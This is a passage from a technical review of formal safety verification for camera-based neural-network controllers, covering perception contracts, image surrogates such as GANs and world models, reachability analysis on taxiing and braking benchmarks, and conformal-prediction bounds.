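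| Car at 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | 1.0 | Errors | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 252 s |
| Car at 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | 1.0 | All four | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 321 s |
| Farm robot | 1.0 | Errors | 14 of 14 | 4 of 11 | 4.6 s |
| Farm robot | 1.0 | All four | 14 of 14 | 11 of 11 | 3.4 s |

(The paper's text gives 30 of 30 for the car at 2.8 m/s with all four inputs, but two of its tables give the same lower figure.) Relaxing the invariant had the largest effect. It turned eight troublesome regions into clean ones and cut the time per clean region to about a tenth.

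One contract from the lane study applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of centre and points about 6° to 9° back towards it. Let a be the error in distance, in metres, and b the error in heading, in radians, where positive errors make the car steer too far left. If a + b is below 0.163, the contract accepts the percept as long as b is below 0.132, or 7.6°. If a + b is between 0.163 and 0.415, it accepts the percept only under a further condition, roughly that the car is more than 1.1 m left of centre. It rejects the percept if a + b is any larger. The contract sets no limit on negative errors, which only make the car steer harder towards the centre.

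Astorga and colleagues compared their contracts with the discs by training both on one type of road and testing them on three. They measured how often each method correctly classified a percept as acceptable or unacceptable. In clean regions, the discs averaged 96.4% and the contracts 99.9%. In the other regions, the discs averaged 57% and the contracts over 96%. But the disc method took about 5 seconds per region, compared with more than 90 for a contract, and it returned a result in all 40 regions.

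The team acknowledges that they did not strictly prove some of these contracts. Gurobi approximates trigonometric functions, so it sometimes returned false counterexamples, which they checked with a second solver, Z3. When Gurobi returned only false counterexamples, they accepted the contract.

Both lane studies also leave part of the invariant without contracts. The proof needs an M for every state in the invariant, but the cells stop at headings of 15°, while the relaxed invariant with ρ = 1.0 allows headings of up to 57°. Suppose the car is centred and straight, and bad percepts make it steer fully left. No single step breaks the invariant, so a valid contract may accept all these percepts. With the constants of Astorga and colleagues, the heading passes 15° after six steps, or 0.3 seconds, when V is only 0.62. The car is then in a state with no contracts or test images. To fix this, one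 could extend the cells to cover the whole invariant, or require every permitted percept to lead back into some cell.

The farm robot's cells have the same problem, although its invariant fits the safety limits well. Under the invariant, a robot that begins from a permitted start stays within about 0.36 m of the centre and 29° of straight, just inside the limits of 0.38 m and 30°.

### Removing conditions until the proof succeeds

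If no contract exists for all of E₀, the system may still be safe in part of it. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) presents DaRePC, an algorithm that automates the search for that part. The algorithm starts with a set of conditions in which the system is known to work, such as normal daylight, and a wider range that the engineers want to cover.

The algorithm fits the centre of M to sampled percepts by regression. It then fits a radius that varies with the state, chosen so that a target share of the samples falls inside. Here M comes from the data alone, and the safety claim enters afterwards, when a reachability tool computes where the system could go if perception returned anything in M. There are three possible results:

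- If every reachable set lies inside the safe set, the algorithm returns M and the current range of conditions.
- If some reachable set lies entirely outside the safe set, it returns the starts and conditions as a counterexample.
- If a reachable set is partly outside, it splits the initial states, removes conditions in which the percepts are far from the truth, and fits M again.

Li and colleagues applied this to an aircraft that lands using a camera and a drone that flies through a series of gates. The aircraft follows a 3° slope at 10 m/s from 2.3 km out and has to stay inside a sequence of shrinking boxes. A network finds marked points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The drone has to stay inside a tube through the gates. It estimates its position with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses and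 gives more weight to those that match the camera image.

| | Aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, angle of the sun | Fog, ambient light |
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance in the fitted data | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Simulated runs in the accepted conditions | 30, all safe | 20, all safe |
| Conformance during those runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
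| Simulated runs in the removed conditions | 10, of which 8 unsafe | 20, of which 19 unsafe |

For the aircraft, the algorithm removed most conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15, on a scale where 1.0 is normal. It also removed a region with nearly normal light (0.95 to 1.1) and the sun 14° to 23° from the runway direction, because glare hid the runway points. At the same sun angles and ambient light of 0.4 to 0.6, the sun compensated for the low ambient light, and the landing was provably safe under M. For the drone, the accepted conditions formed a rounded region around clear air and full light.

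The removed conditions had high failure rates, which suggests that the algorithm discarded few good ones. When the range of starting positions was widened, including heights up to 20 m above or below the planned 120 m rather than up to 2 m, the algorithm returned a counterexample for the aircraft. All 30 simulated runs from the starting positions and conditions it identified were unsafe.

The statistical guarantee is weaker than it appears. Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate that about 34,500 samples are enough for a one-percentage-point margin at 99.9% confidence, and they took 40,000. But the inequality applies to a set M chosen before anyone looks at the samples, and they used the same samples to determine M. The resulting error may be small with so many samples, though a separate test set, like the one in the lane study, would avoid the problem. The drone's particle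 filter also depends on earlier images, which M doesn't account for. Li and colleagues sampled along the planned path, so the filter's history is realistic only for that path.

*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) requires the aircraft to converge to the planned path as well as stay in a safe set. M must therefore be small enough that a Lyapunov function V decreases everywhere outside a target region, whichever percept in M the controller receives. The tool CROWN computes an upper bound on the rate of change of V in each cell of a grid. If the bounds do not guarantee that V decreases there, the algorithm narrows the conditions and tries again.

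They tested this on a similar landing system, in which the camera supplies only the position and onboard sensors supply the orientation. One set of images came from a simulator with the same ranges of light and sun angle as before. The other came from Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with ambient light from 0.6 to 1.0 and a snow setting from 0 to 0.4. For both sets, the algorithm found a contract and an irregularly shaped range of conditions.

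The target region is V ≤ 6.48, which keeps the position error within 3.6 m. An aircraft that starts in this region stays in it as long as its percepts stay in M. The guarantee is much less useful for an aircraft that starts outside, because the proof only requires V to fall by 0.001 per second. The approach lasts about 230 seconds, so the guaranteed decrease in V before touchdown is only 0.23. The aircraft probably converges far faster, but the proof does not establish this.

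### Error bounds from smoothness

All these studies measure containment only at sampled states, so they don't guarantee it at the states in between. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2020) bounds the error between samples by assuming that it changes smoothly with the state. Suppose the perception error is at most ε at every sampled state and changes by at most L for each metre the vehicle moves. If every state is within a distance r of some sample, the error is at most ε + L r everywhere. For example, if samples are 20 cm apart on a line, the error at each is at most 10 cm, and L = 0.5, then r is 10 cm and the bound is 15 cm.

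They use such bounds to design a controller that keeps a vehicle with linear dynamics close to the sampled states, where the bounds are tight. Hsieh and colleagues take the controller as given and derive how much perception error it can tolerate.

If L is correct, the smoothness argument covers every unsampled state, which no conformance score can do. But nobody can calculate L for a real camera and a real scene, and an estimate of L from images describes only the samples. Some errors are also not smooth. If a network switches from one lane marking to the next as the car moves a few centimetres, its percept changes by a whole lane width. Dense sampling also requires too many images, since twenty values for each of six state variables make 64 million, before any variation in the light.

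### Why 90% conformance is not a 90% chance of safety

Mitra's team proved that the abstract lane-tracking and aircraft-landing systems are safe. The magazine Nautilus reported that the team had "managed to prove the safety" of the systems, but the proof carries over to a real system only if every percept is in M, and M contained the percepts from fewer than 100% of the sampled images. The 2025 paper blurs the distinction between containing every percept and containing a share of them. It defines a contract as containing every percept, then states as a theorem that its algorithm returns a contract, although the fitting step is designed to include only a chosen share.

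The chance that the vehicle stays safe can be far higher than the conformance figure, and Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading a conformance of 90% as a 90% chance of safety. A percept outside M need not be harmful, because a disc leaves out many acceptable percepts. Even a percept that breaks the invariant may be harmless if the next image corrects it. Near the lane centre, the strict version of M is empty and conformance is zero, yet the car is in no danger. In the landing study, each of the 30 runs in accepted conditions produced about 1,000 percepts, of which 14 on average fell outside M. All 30 runs were safe, and only one left the computed reachable sets.

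The chance of safety can also be far lower than 90%. Suppose engineers sample an aircraft's 2.3 km approach evenly, and every percept is in M except over the last 230 m, where the network always fails. Conformance is 90%, but every landing passes through the last 230 m, so every landing may fail. Lighting can have a similar effect. Suppose dusk makes up a tenth of the test images and the network fails only at dusk. A vehicle that works mainly at dusk is then nearly always in danger, although the same network, with the same conformance score, would be nearly always safe in a vehicle that almost never works at dusk.

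As with the error bounds for the taxiing aircraft, the proof applies only to runs in which every percept conforms. If 90% of percepts conformed, independently of one another, the proof would cover about 0.5% of 50-image runs. Real errors come in clusters, so more runs have no errors, but the runs that do have them are worse. Converting a conformance score into a probability of safety requires knowing which states and conditions the vehicle meets, how errors follow one another, and what happens after a percept falls outside M.

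## Verifying with a model of the camera images

A perception contract leaves the network out of the proof, which concerns only a set of permitted percepts. The opposite approach keeps the real network and replaces the camera with a function ŝ that a verifier can analyse. This *surrogate* computes an image from the state x and a few further numbers z, which account for everything else that changes the picture. The loop becomes

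x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(ŝ(x(t), z(t))))).

The combined function g(h(ŝ(x, z))) takes a few numbers and returns an action, so tools for verifying neural controllers that read the state directly can in principle verify it too. But a proof covers only the images that the surrogate can generate.

### Cameras written as geometry

Such a function can come from optics. In a pinhole camera, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears F X / Z from the middle of the image, where F is the focal length. If the scene contains only a few lines at known positions, the vehicle's state determines the whole image.

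Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, wrote this calculation as a neural network and set its weights by hand. Their aircraft approaches a runway, which appears as two straight lines in a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels. The camera network and the control network are joined into one larger network, which existing verifiers can analyse if all its neurons are ReLUs, units that compute max(x, 0). ReLU networks cannot divide by Z exactly, so they describe the aircraft by where the ends of the runway appear in the image, which moves the division into the equations of motion. The camera network then only has to compute which pixels each line crosses, by comparing signs. This takes 68 neurons per pixel for each line, or about 35,000 for both lines, compared with 256 in the control network.

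The verifier took an average of 76 seconds per region of states and found the network safe. The specification was narrow, since the unsafe set was one exact combination of position, height and pitch, and the check covered only 20 steps, or two seconds. The printed algorithm also overwrites its verdict at every region, so it would return "safe" whenever the last region is safe, even if an earlier one was unsafe. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that their camera model has no image noise and that higher resolutions would need a more efficient method.

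Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, verify systems in scenes made of coloured triangles, where the image depends only on which pixel each corner falls in. The camera positions that keep every corner in its pixel form a region with flat sides, and the camera takes the same image from anywhere inside it. One run of the network therefore gives the command for the whole region, so the method does not need to analyse the network, however large it is. The algorithm moves the region according to that command, divides the result into new regions of identical images, and repeats until every region reaches the target or one hits an obstacle.

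The difficulty is the number of regions. The camera in Habeeb and colleagues' main case study is 49 pixels wide, and one pixel covers about 29 cm at 20 metres. If a hundred corners are that far away, one of them crosses a pixel border about every 3 mm as the camera moves sideways. The simulated drone mostly started from 1 cm cubes. When the researchers grouped regions with the same command, proofs for a 9.5-metre flight took 3 to 40 minutes. A start region of one cubic metre would contain a million such cubes. Also, the camera always points the same way, and nothing in the scene moves.

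Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, treat a scene as a stack of cut-out pictures, each with its own movement. In one example, a robot has two linked arms. The first arm's picture rotates about a fixed point. The second arm's picture also rotates, and it shifts with the end of the first arm. For every pixel of each picture, the method computes two linear functions of the movement, one never above the true brightness and one never below it. It then combines these bounds according to which picture covers which. The combined bounds enclose every image the scene can produce. Estornell and colleagues point out that a learned surrogate may not cover all of these images.

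In all three methods, the image calculation is exact or conservative, so any mismatch with the real camera comes from the description of the scene. Worn paint, glare and wet asphalt are hard to describe with lines and triangles.

### Cameras learned from images

Engineers can instead train a network to generate the images. In a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a generator is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, while the second network is trained to tell them apart. A conditional GAN also takes the state as input, so it can generate the view from 3 metres left of the centre line, for example. Random numbers called *latents* vary the images generated for the same state.

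Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to the taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They took 10,000 images in a flight simulator along a 200-metre stretch of runway and reduced each to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. Two latents were meant to capture the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines whether a centre-line dash is in view. Their first generator was too complex for the verifier, so they trained a smaller network to copy it.

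Katz and colleagues also trained a small generator directly as a GAN. It learned to produce images of the runway only as it looks between two dashes, a common failure called *mode collapse*. A safety proof would not reveal this problem, because the verifier checks only images the generator can produce. They therefore measured the distance from each training image to the most similar image the generator could produce. This measure clearly distinguished the collapsed generator from the good one. However, it used the generators' training images, and two images with similar pixels can still lead to different percepts.

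Latents also make verification harder because they have no physical meaning, so it is unclear which range of values to check. A wide range produces images that no camera would take. Katz and colleagues saw strange artefacts in images generated near the edges of the range and cut it from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the combinations of latent values.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) use a world model (a network that learns to generate observations of an environment) without latents, so the state alone determines the image. They train the model to be accurate in the parts of the image that the controller is sensitive to. They find these parts by covering small patches of each image and recording how much the controller's action changes. A second term in the training loss penalises any difference between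 the controller's actions for the generated and real images. In a test where a car must climb a hill, adding this term reduced the average error in the action from 0.248 to 0.018.

If this second term gets too much weight, the images become much less accurate while the controller's actions hardly change. The model then reproduces the image features that this controller responds to rather than what the camera records, so it may be wrong for a different controller.

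In four control problems, the bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. Part of this gain comes from Geng and colleagues simplifying the problem by assuming that each state has only one image. This assumption is reasonable for the simple simulated games that make up three of their four tests. On a real road, however, the same place looks different at noon and at dusk, and a deterministic model covers only one of these images.

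Akinwande and colleagues keep the variation but give it a physical meaning. In the colour version of their braking benchmark, z is the height of the sun. The state determines a stack of intermediate pictures, and z changes only the scale and brightness of each. Changing the sun's height therefore doesn't move the obstacle in the image, but shadows that lengthen towards evening are probably hard to draw. They fit the model to images alone, without tuning it to a controller. It has 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds.

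### One step of the check

The table shows how a box of states changes over one step of the braking benchmark. The pixel, percept and braking values are invented, and the rest are calculated from the benchmark's equations.

| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the obstacle | 30.0 m | 30.6 m |
| Speed | 15.0 m/s | 15.3 m/s |
| Height of the sun | 0° | 90° |
| Brightness of one pixel (0 to 1) | 0.35 | 0.60 |
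| Percept: estimated distance | 28.9 m | 32.1 m |
| Braking command (0 to 1) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Deceleration | 5.23 m/s² | 6.31 m/s² |
| Next distance, 0.05 s later | 29.23 m | 29.85 m |
| Next speed | 14.68 m/s | 15.04 m/s |

The verifier bounds every pixel over the whole box of states and sun heights. It then bounds the percept over those images, the command over those percepts, and the next state over those commands. The distance range widens from 60 to 61.5 cm and the speed range from 0.30 to 0.35 m/s. The next step starts from this larger box.

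Much of the growth comes from bounding each pixel of the image separately. Suppose a white line one pixel wide could be in any of three columns. Separate bounds allow each column to be black or white, so they also allow images with three lines or none. The network may respond erratically to such images, and the verifier has to include those responses.

Linear bounds reduce this problem by tracking how each pixel depends on the state. They require a rule for every kind of neuron. For example, if the input x of a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, its output is at least x, at least 0, and at most 0.75(x + 1). The verifier chains such inequalities from the state to the action, so the final bounds still reflect that a larger distance goes with certain pixels and a weaker braking command.

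Geng and colleagues compared several ways of computing the bounds on their braking system over 20 steps. Plain intervals bounded the safety margin to a range 1.96 metres wide and took 0.13 seconds per box. A fast version of linear bounds gave 0.62 metres in 1.9 seconds, and a more thorough version gave 0.23 metres in 98 seconds. They chose the fast linear version because they needed thousands of runs.

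If the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the box of starting states. Which split helps most depends partly on what the camera shows. In Geng and colleagues' CartPole test, a cart balances a pole, and the image shows the cart's position but not its velocity. A change in velocity therefore doesn't affect the current image, but it moves the cart in all later images. To account for such delayed effects, they simulate a run from the centre of each half of every possible split and choose the split for which the controller's actions differ most. When they halved every variable, 21.9% of the CartPole starts remained undecided at the time limit. Their full rule, which treats boxes containing both safe and unsafe starts differently, reduced this to 8.2%.

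### The taxiing aircraft

Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's states into 128 × 128 cells, each 17 cm wide and covering about half a degree of heading. For every cell, they found the smallest and largest steering angle the network could command over all states in the cell and all permitted latents. From these angles they computed a box of next states, then marked every cell that the box touched as a possible successor. They could then follow the aircraft over time just by looking up each cell's successors.

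For most starting states on the runway, the check proved that the aircraft stays on it. The check was inconclusive for states near the edges with the aircraft pointing outwards. When the aircraft started within 10 metres of the centre line, with its heading within 10° of the line's direction, the reachable set shrank for 16 seconds and then stayed the same, near that line.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, identified two reasons this method overestimates the set of reachable states. It computes the range of steering angles but ignores which state each angle belongs to, so they analyse the surrogate, the network and the equations of motion as one function. It also rounds the result out to whole cells after every step, so they chain several steps together before rounding.

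The final reachable set covered 661 cells with the original method, 383 with the combined function, and 240 with two steps chained together. The two-step set is 64% smaller than the original. (The paper's conclusion gives the reduction as 175%, which is how much larger the original set is than the two-step set.) The two-step analysis took 3,955 hours of computing time, compared with 51 for the one-step analysis. But when Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells, only the two-step analysis could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

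### Emergency braking

Cai and colleagues also introduced the braking benchmark, in which the network controls the brakes 20 times a second. They divided the starting states into 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s. Their printed formula gives a deceleration of at most 0.0132 m/s², so a car would need at least 38 minutes to stop from 30 m/s. The formula's values make sense if they are the fraction of 30 m/s that the car loses in each step. They then agree with the constants that Akinwande and colleagues read from the released model, 2.53 m/s² without braking and 7.93 m/s² with full braking.

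Simulations found collisions starting from 3,463 cells. The table shows how many cells the analysis proved safe, both for this controller and for slower versions that act 10 or 5 times a second.

| Controller | Cells with a simulated collision | Proved safe, one step at a time | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times a second | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 |
| 10 times a second | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 |
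| 5 times a second | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 |

When it computed one step at a time, the analysis could not prove that even a barely moving car 60 metres from the obstacle was safe. The car moves at most 1.5 cm per step, but rounding the computed set out to whole cells lets it advance 60 cm per step. After about a hundred steps, the set reaches the obstacle. (The paper's appendix swaps the labels of the fastest and slowest controllers.)

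Reducing the control frequency made the car slightly less safe but much easier to verify. In the table, the time between roundings appears to matter most. Rounding every 0.1 seconds gives 384 or 390 safe cells, depending on the controller, and rounding every 0.2 seconds gives 2,892 or 2,859. This is probably because a car that does not brake takes 0.12 seconds to lose 0.3 m/s, the height of one cell. If the tool rounds more often than that, it can keep such a car in the same speed row forever.

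At the original frequency, 3,868 cells (38.7%) remained inconclusive. Three chained steps were the practical limit, because the combined network grows with every step.

### Resolving all 10,000 cells

Akinwande and colleagues took the same greyscale GAN and resolved every cell. They did not round to the grid after each step. Instead, they followed each starting cell's own box until its speed was certain to be zero or a collision became possible. For every cell, they tried several analyses in order of cost:

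- They simulated 5,000 random starts and latents. If any run ended in a collision, they marked the whole cell as unsafe.
- They followed the box forward with linear bounds.
- They adjusted the bounds to make them tighter and split the cell into as many as 36 pieces (144 for three difficult cells).
- They analysed several steps at once.
- They computed backward from the obstacle and checked that the forward set could no longer reach it.

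| Analysis that decided the cell | Greyscale, GAN | Colour, world model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation found a collision | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Tighter bounds and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Several steps at once | 3 | 0 |
| Backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |

Classifying the greyscale version's cells as safe (6,536) or unsafe (3,464) took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on cells the earlier method had left open. Akinwande and colleagues list 374 GPU-hours for the earlier method in their comparison table, but Cai and colleagues attribute that figure to the controller that acts 10 times a second. The proofs assume that rounding errors in the 32-bit arithmetic do not affect any bound. Akinwande and colleagues looked for such errors but do not claim to have ruled them out.

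The colour GAN that Cai and colleagues released did not fit in GPU memory, so Akinwande and colleagues used their own world model instead. They resolved 8,175 cells, or 82%, in 550 GPU-hours, and had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells. They estimate that the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours, because the last fifth of the greyscale cells took more than five times as long as the rest.

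They also simplified the colour version by replacing the perception network. The released network contains *attention* layers, which use the image to calculate how strongly each part of it should influence the others. These layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and such products are hard to bound tightly. The table shows what they achieved with each network within about 10 GPU-hours.

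| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, as released | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.166 m |

Verifying the most accurate network took about an hour per cell, and verifying the convolutional one took about five minutes. Choosing the network that was easiest to verify would more than double the perception error.

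### What the brakes decide without the camera

As noted earlier, most of the 3,464 unsafe cells contain a start from which even full braking comes too late. The share of such starts follows from the stopping distance, which is v² / (2a) metres for a car at speed v with deceleration a. With the unsafe set that Akinwande and colleagues use, a start is hopeless if it is closer than v² / (2 × 7.93). The share of the 60 m by 30 m/s grid that is hopeless is

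(1 / 1,800) × ∫₀³⁰ v² / 15.86 dv = 567 / 1,800 = 31.5%.

A requirement to stop at least 2 metres short of the obstacle would raise the hopeless share to 34.9%, more than the 34.6% falsified under the current definition. The paper does not make this comparison, but the calculation needs only its constants.

The same calculation with 2.53 m/s² gives the starting states from which the car stops in time without braking. They make up 38.7% of the grid, and the network cannot cause a collision from any of them. Counting whole cells with time steps of 0.05 seconds divides the benchmark into three parts.

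| Cells | Approximate number | Greyscale result |
|---|---|---|
| Some start collides even with full braking | 3,320 | All unsafe |
| Every start stops in time without braking | 3,775 | All safe |
| The outcome depends on the network and controller | 2,905 | About 2,760 safe, 145 unsafe |

The network and controller therefore pass in about 95% of the cells where their behaviour matters. The calculation does not show whether the 145 failures come from bad percepts or from a controller that brakes too late even when the percept is right.

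The count also helps explain the results of the analyses. On the greyscale version, backward analysis decided 3,774 cells, almost exactly the number that are safe without braking. The other analyses proved 2,762 cells safe, which matches the number where the network matters. The paper does not say that these are the same cells, but the matching numbers make it likely. If so, backward analysis mostly proved the cells that are safe with any network, and nearly all the difficult work went into the cells where the network matters.

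The 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues earlier proved safe at 20 steps a second are all among the 3,774. If the 3,774 are the cells that need no braking, the three-step analysis proved nothing that depends on the network, and a basic physics calculation would have proved more cells safe. For the colour version, the proof depends on the network for at least 900 of the 4,677 safe cells.

### How closely the surrogate matches the camera

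All these results concern the surrogate, so their value depends on how accurate its images are. Akinwande and colleagues compared the images from several surrogates with simulator images that were not used to train their own models. They measured the typical pixel error on a scale from 0 to 1 and the *structural similarity*, which is 1 for identical images and falls when shapes and edges differ.

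| Benchmark | Surrogate | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Small GAN generator | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

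The world models do better than the GANs in every comparison, but they had an advantage in the braking ones. The colour model received the true height of the sun for each image, while the GAN used the middle value of each latent. The test images also came from new simulator runs, which may look different from the unpublished images used to train the GANs. In the taxiing comparison, the GAN had the advantage because it was trained on the test images, but the world model still had the smaller error.

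The only benchmark with every cell resolved uses the surrogate with the lowest structural similarity in the table. According to the appendix by Cai and colleagues, the greyscale generator takes four latents from a standard normal distribution, but the check covers only values between −0.01 and 0.01. The chance that all four latents in a random draw fall in that range is about four in a billion. The proof therefore covers close to one image per distance, rather than the variety the generator was meant to learn.

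The colour model covers every height of the sun, but not rain, fog or other obstacles. Its measured similarity is an average over test images, but a single badly drawn image in the wrong state can make a safety proof fail. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects the surrogate to the camera, and that they trained their models only on simulated images.

Cai and colleagues accept that the vehicle may be unsafe even if the surrogate system is safe. They argue that their method can still analyse whole sets of states, which simulation and testing cannot do. The greyscale result supports this claim. It establishes that, for about 2,760 cells, no starting state leads to a collision in the model under any permitted latent, which 5,000 simulated runs per cell could not have established. Santa Cruz and Shoukry prefer geometry because it needs no such comparison with sampled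 images, but their method has so far handled only a runway made of two lines.

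## Putting a probability on staying safe

Nobody can give an upper bound on the perception error of a real camera and network, and a surrogate covers only the images it can generate. But engineers can record the real loop in operation and use the recordings to support the claim that a new run will stay safe with at least a given probability. The recordings cannot prove that every run is safe.

### One score for each run

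Suppose engineers record 19 runs of a lane-keeping car. They take the true position from a more accurate positioning system and record the largest perception error in each run. If nothing sets a twentieth run apart from the others, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The probability that it ranks largest is 1/20, so with 95% probability, no error in the new run exceeds the largest one on record.

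This method, *conformal prediction*, requires the scores to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. Scores from runs of the same software are exchangeable if the runs' starting states and conditions are independent draws from one distribution. The engineers don't need to know anything about the network or the shape of the error distribution.

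In general, they sort the n scores and take the one in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the share of failures they accept and the brackets mean rounding up. For α = 5% and 19 runs, this is 20 × 0.95 = 19, the largest score. With 18 runs, 19 × 0.95 = 18.05 rounds up to 19. There is no nineteenth score, so the rule gives no finite bound. With 1,000 runs it selects the 951st score, and the 49 worst runs no longer affect the bound.

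Taking one score per run allows the errors within a run to depend on each other in any way, because the rule compares only whole runs. If the engineers instead pooled all 1,900 image errors from 19 runs of 100 steps, the rule would, even if it worked, give a bound for a single image, and about five images in a new run would exceed it. The rule would also lose its justification, because images from one run share the same glare and worn paint, so an error at step 10 makes a similar error at step 11 more likely.

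The disadvantage is that the worst moment of a run sets the bound for the whole run. The engineers could compute a separate bound for each step and combine them with a *union bound*, under which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. To keep the total at 5% over 100 steps, they could allow each step's bound to fail with a probability of only 0.05%. The rule gives a finite bound only if n is at least 1/α − 1, so they would need 1,999 runs instead of 19.

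By the same formula, a bound that fails in at most one run in a million requires 999,999 recorded runs.

The car described earlier by a single equation stays within 2.0 m of the lane centre if no perception error exceeds 1.5 m. If the largest error in 19 recorded runs is 1.4 m, a new run stays within 2.0 m of the centre with at least 95% probability. This holds only for as many steps as the recorded runs lasted. The invariant has no time limit, but the recorded runs provide no evidence about errors at later steps.

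The 95% is also an average over all the sets of runs the engineers might have recorded. If the 19 runs happen to be unusually good, the bound is too low. For independent runs, the chance that the bound covers fewer than 90% of future runs is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. With 1,500 recorded runs, the share of future runs it covers is usually within one percentage point of 95%.

### Error bounds that depend on the state

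If the network is inaccurate only in certain places, a single error bound is looser than necessary everywhere else. In their work on statistical-symbolic verification, Geng and colleagues therefore divide the states into regions and compute a bound for each one. A run's score for a region is the network's largest error while the run is inside that region.

Region i gets its own bound ηᵢ and its own share of failures αᵢ, and the shares add up to α. Let Eᵢ be the event that a new run makes an error larger than ηᵢ in region i. Then

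P(E₁ or E₂ or … or Eₘ) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ = α.

So with probability at least 1 − α, every error in the run stays within the bound for the region where it occurs. This again follows from a union bound, but over regions instead of steps. If seven regions split an α of 5% equally, each region needs 139 runs.

A reachability tool then treats these bounds as certain. From a state in region i, it allows any percept within ηᵢ of the truth. If a real run ever leaves the computed sets, some earlier error must have exceeded its bound, which happens with probability at most α. The run therefore stays in the sets with probability at least 1 − α, and if the sets do not intersect the unsafe set, it is safe with at least that probability.

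The one-equation car shows how setting a separate error bound for each region can help. Suppose the bound is 2 m when the car is within 1 m of the lane centre, and 1 m when it is further out. From the inner region, the car ends the next step at most 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.3 m from the centre. From the outer region, it ends at most 1.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.9 m away. It therefore never leaves the 2.0 m band, although it could if the bound were 2 m everywhere.

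Geng and colleagues choose the regions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and randomly alters the best divisions found so far. It gives more weight to tight bounds where runs visit often and early, because early uncertainty grows during the reachability computation. They use different runs to choose the regions and to set the bounds. If they used the same runs for both, the algorithm would tend to select boundaries that happen to make the recorded errors look small, and the new run would no longer be exchangeable with the old ones.

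They tested the method on two simulated systems. The *mountain car* is a standard exercise in which a weak car must first roll up one hill to gain enough speed for the other, and a network estimates its position from an image. The second is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using 21 laser distance readings. They compared the method with an existing one whose bounds depend on the time step. The existing method weights the errors at each step, with weights fitted on separate runs, and then takes one score per run. They set a 95% target for all bounds.

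| | Mountain car | Racing car |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a run | 90 steps | 50 steps (5 s) |
| Runs for choosing regions, setting bounds, testing | 500, 1,500, 2,000 | 1,000, 1,000, 2,000 |
| Regions in the setting with the smallest sets | 7 | 9 |
| Total size of the reachable sets, bounds by region | 4.36 | 2.456 m² |
| Total size, bounds by time (best setting) | 5.51 | 2.469 m² |
| Test runs within all bounds, by region | 95.2% | 97.5% |
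| Test runs within all bounds, by time | 94.2% | 94.6% |
| Computing time, by region and by time | 256 h and 48 h | 213 h and 196 h |

For the mountain car, region-based bounds made the sets 21% smaller than time-based bounds did, but checking took five times as long. With only two regions, the sets were much larger. For the racing car, the difference in size is only half a percent. The figures below 95% are consistent with the target, because a share measured on 2,000 runs has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Geng and colleagues attribute the racing car's high coverage to the union bound, which counts a bad run several times if it exceeds the bounds of several regions.

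With at least 95% probability, the racing car keeps a safety margin of about 21 cm from the walls, compared with 20 cm for the time-based bounds. Its controller always steers fully left or fully right, so the computed sets keep splitting into branches. Merging similar branches and keeping at most 100 gave the same margin as keeping 300, and the check took half as long. With only 25 branches, the margin shrank to 9 cm.

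Like the drone described earlier, the racing car uses a particle filter, so its errors depend on earlier readings. Recording whole runs accounts for this dependence because every recorded error comes from a filter with a realistic history.

In the mountain car experiment, Geng and colleagues blurred the images to test whether the guarantee holds when conditions change. It did, but the recorded runs used to compute the bounds had the same blur as the test runs. The experiment therefore shows that the network's training images don't have to match those in the runs, which conformal prediction never required. They also report splitting the starting positions into 200 pieces, each 0.0001 wide. Those pieces would cover only a fifth of the stated range, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

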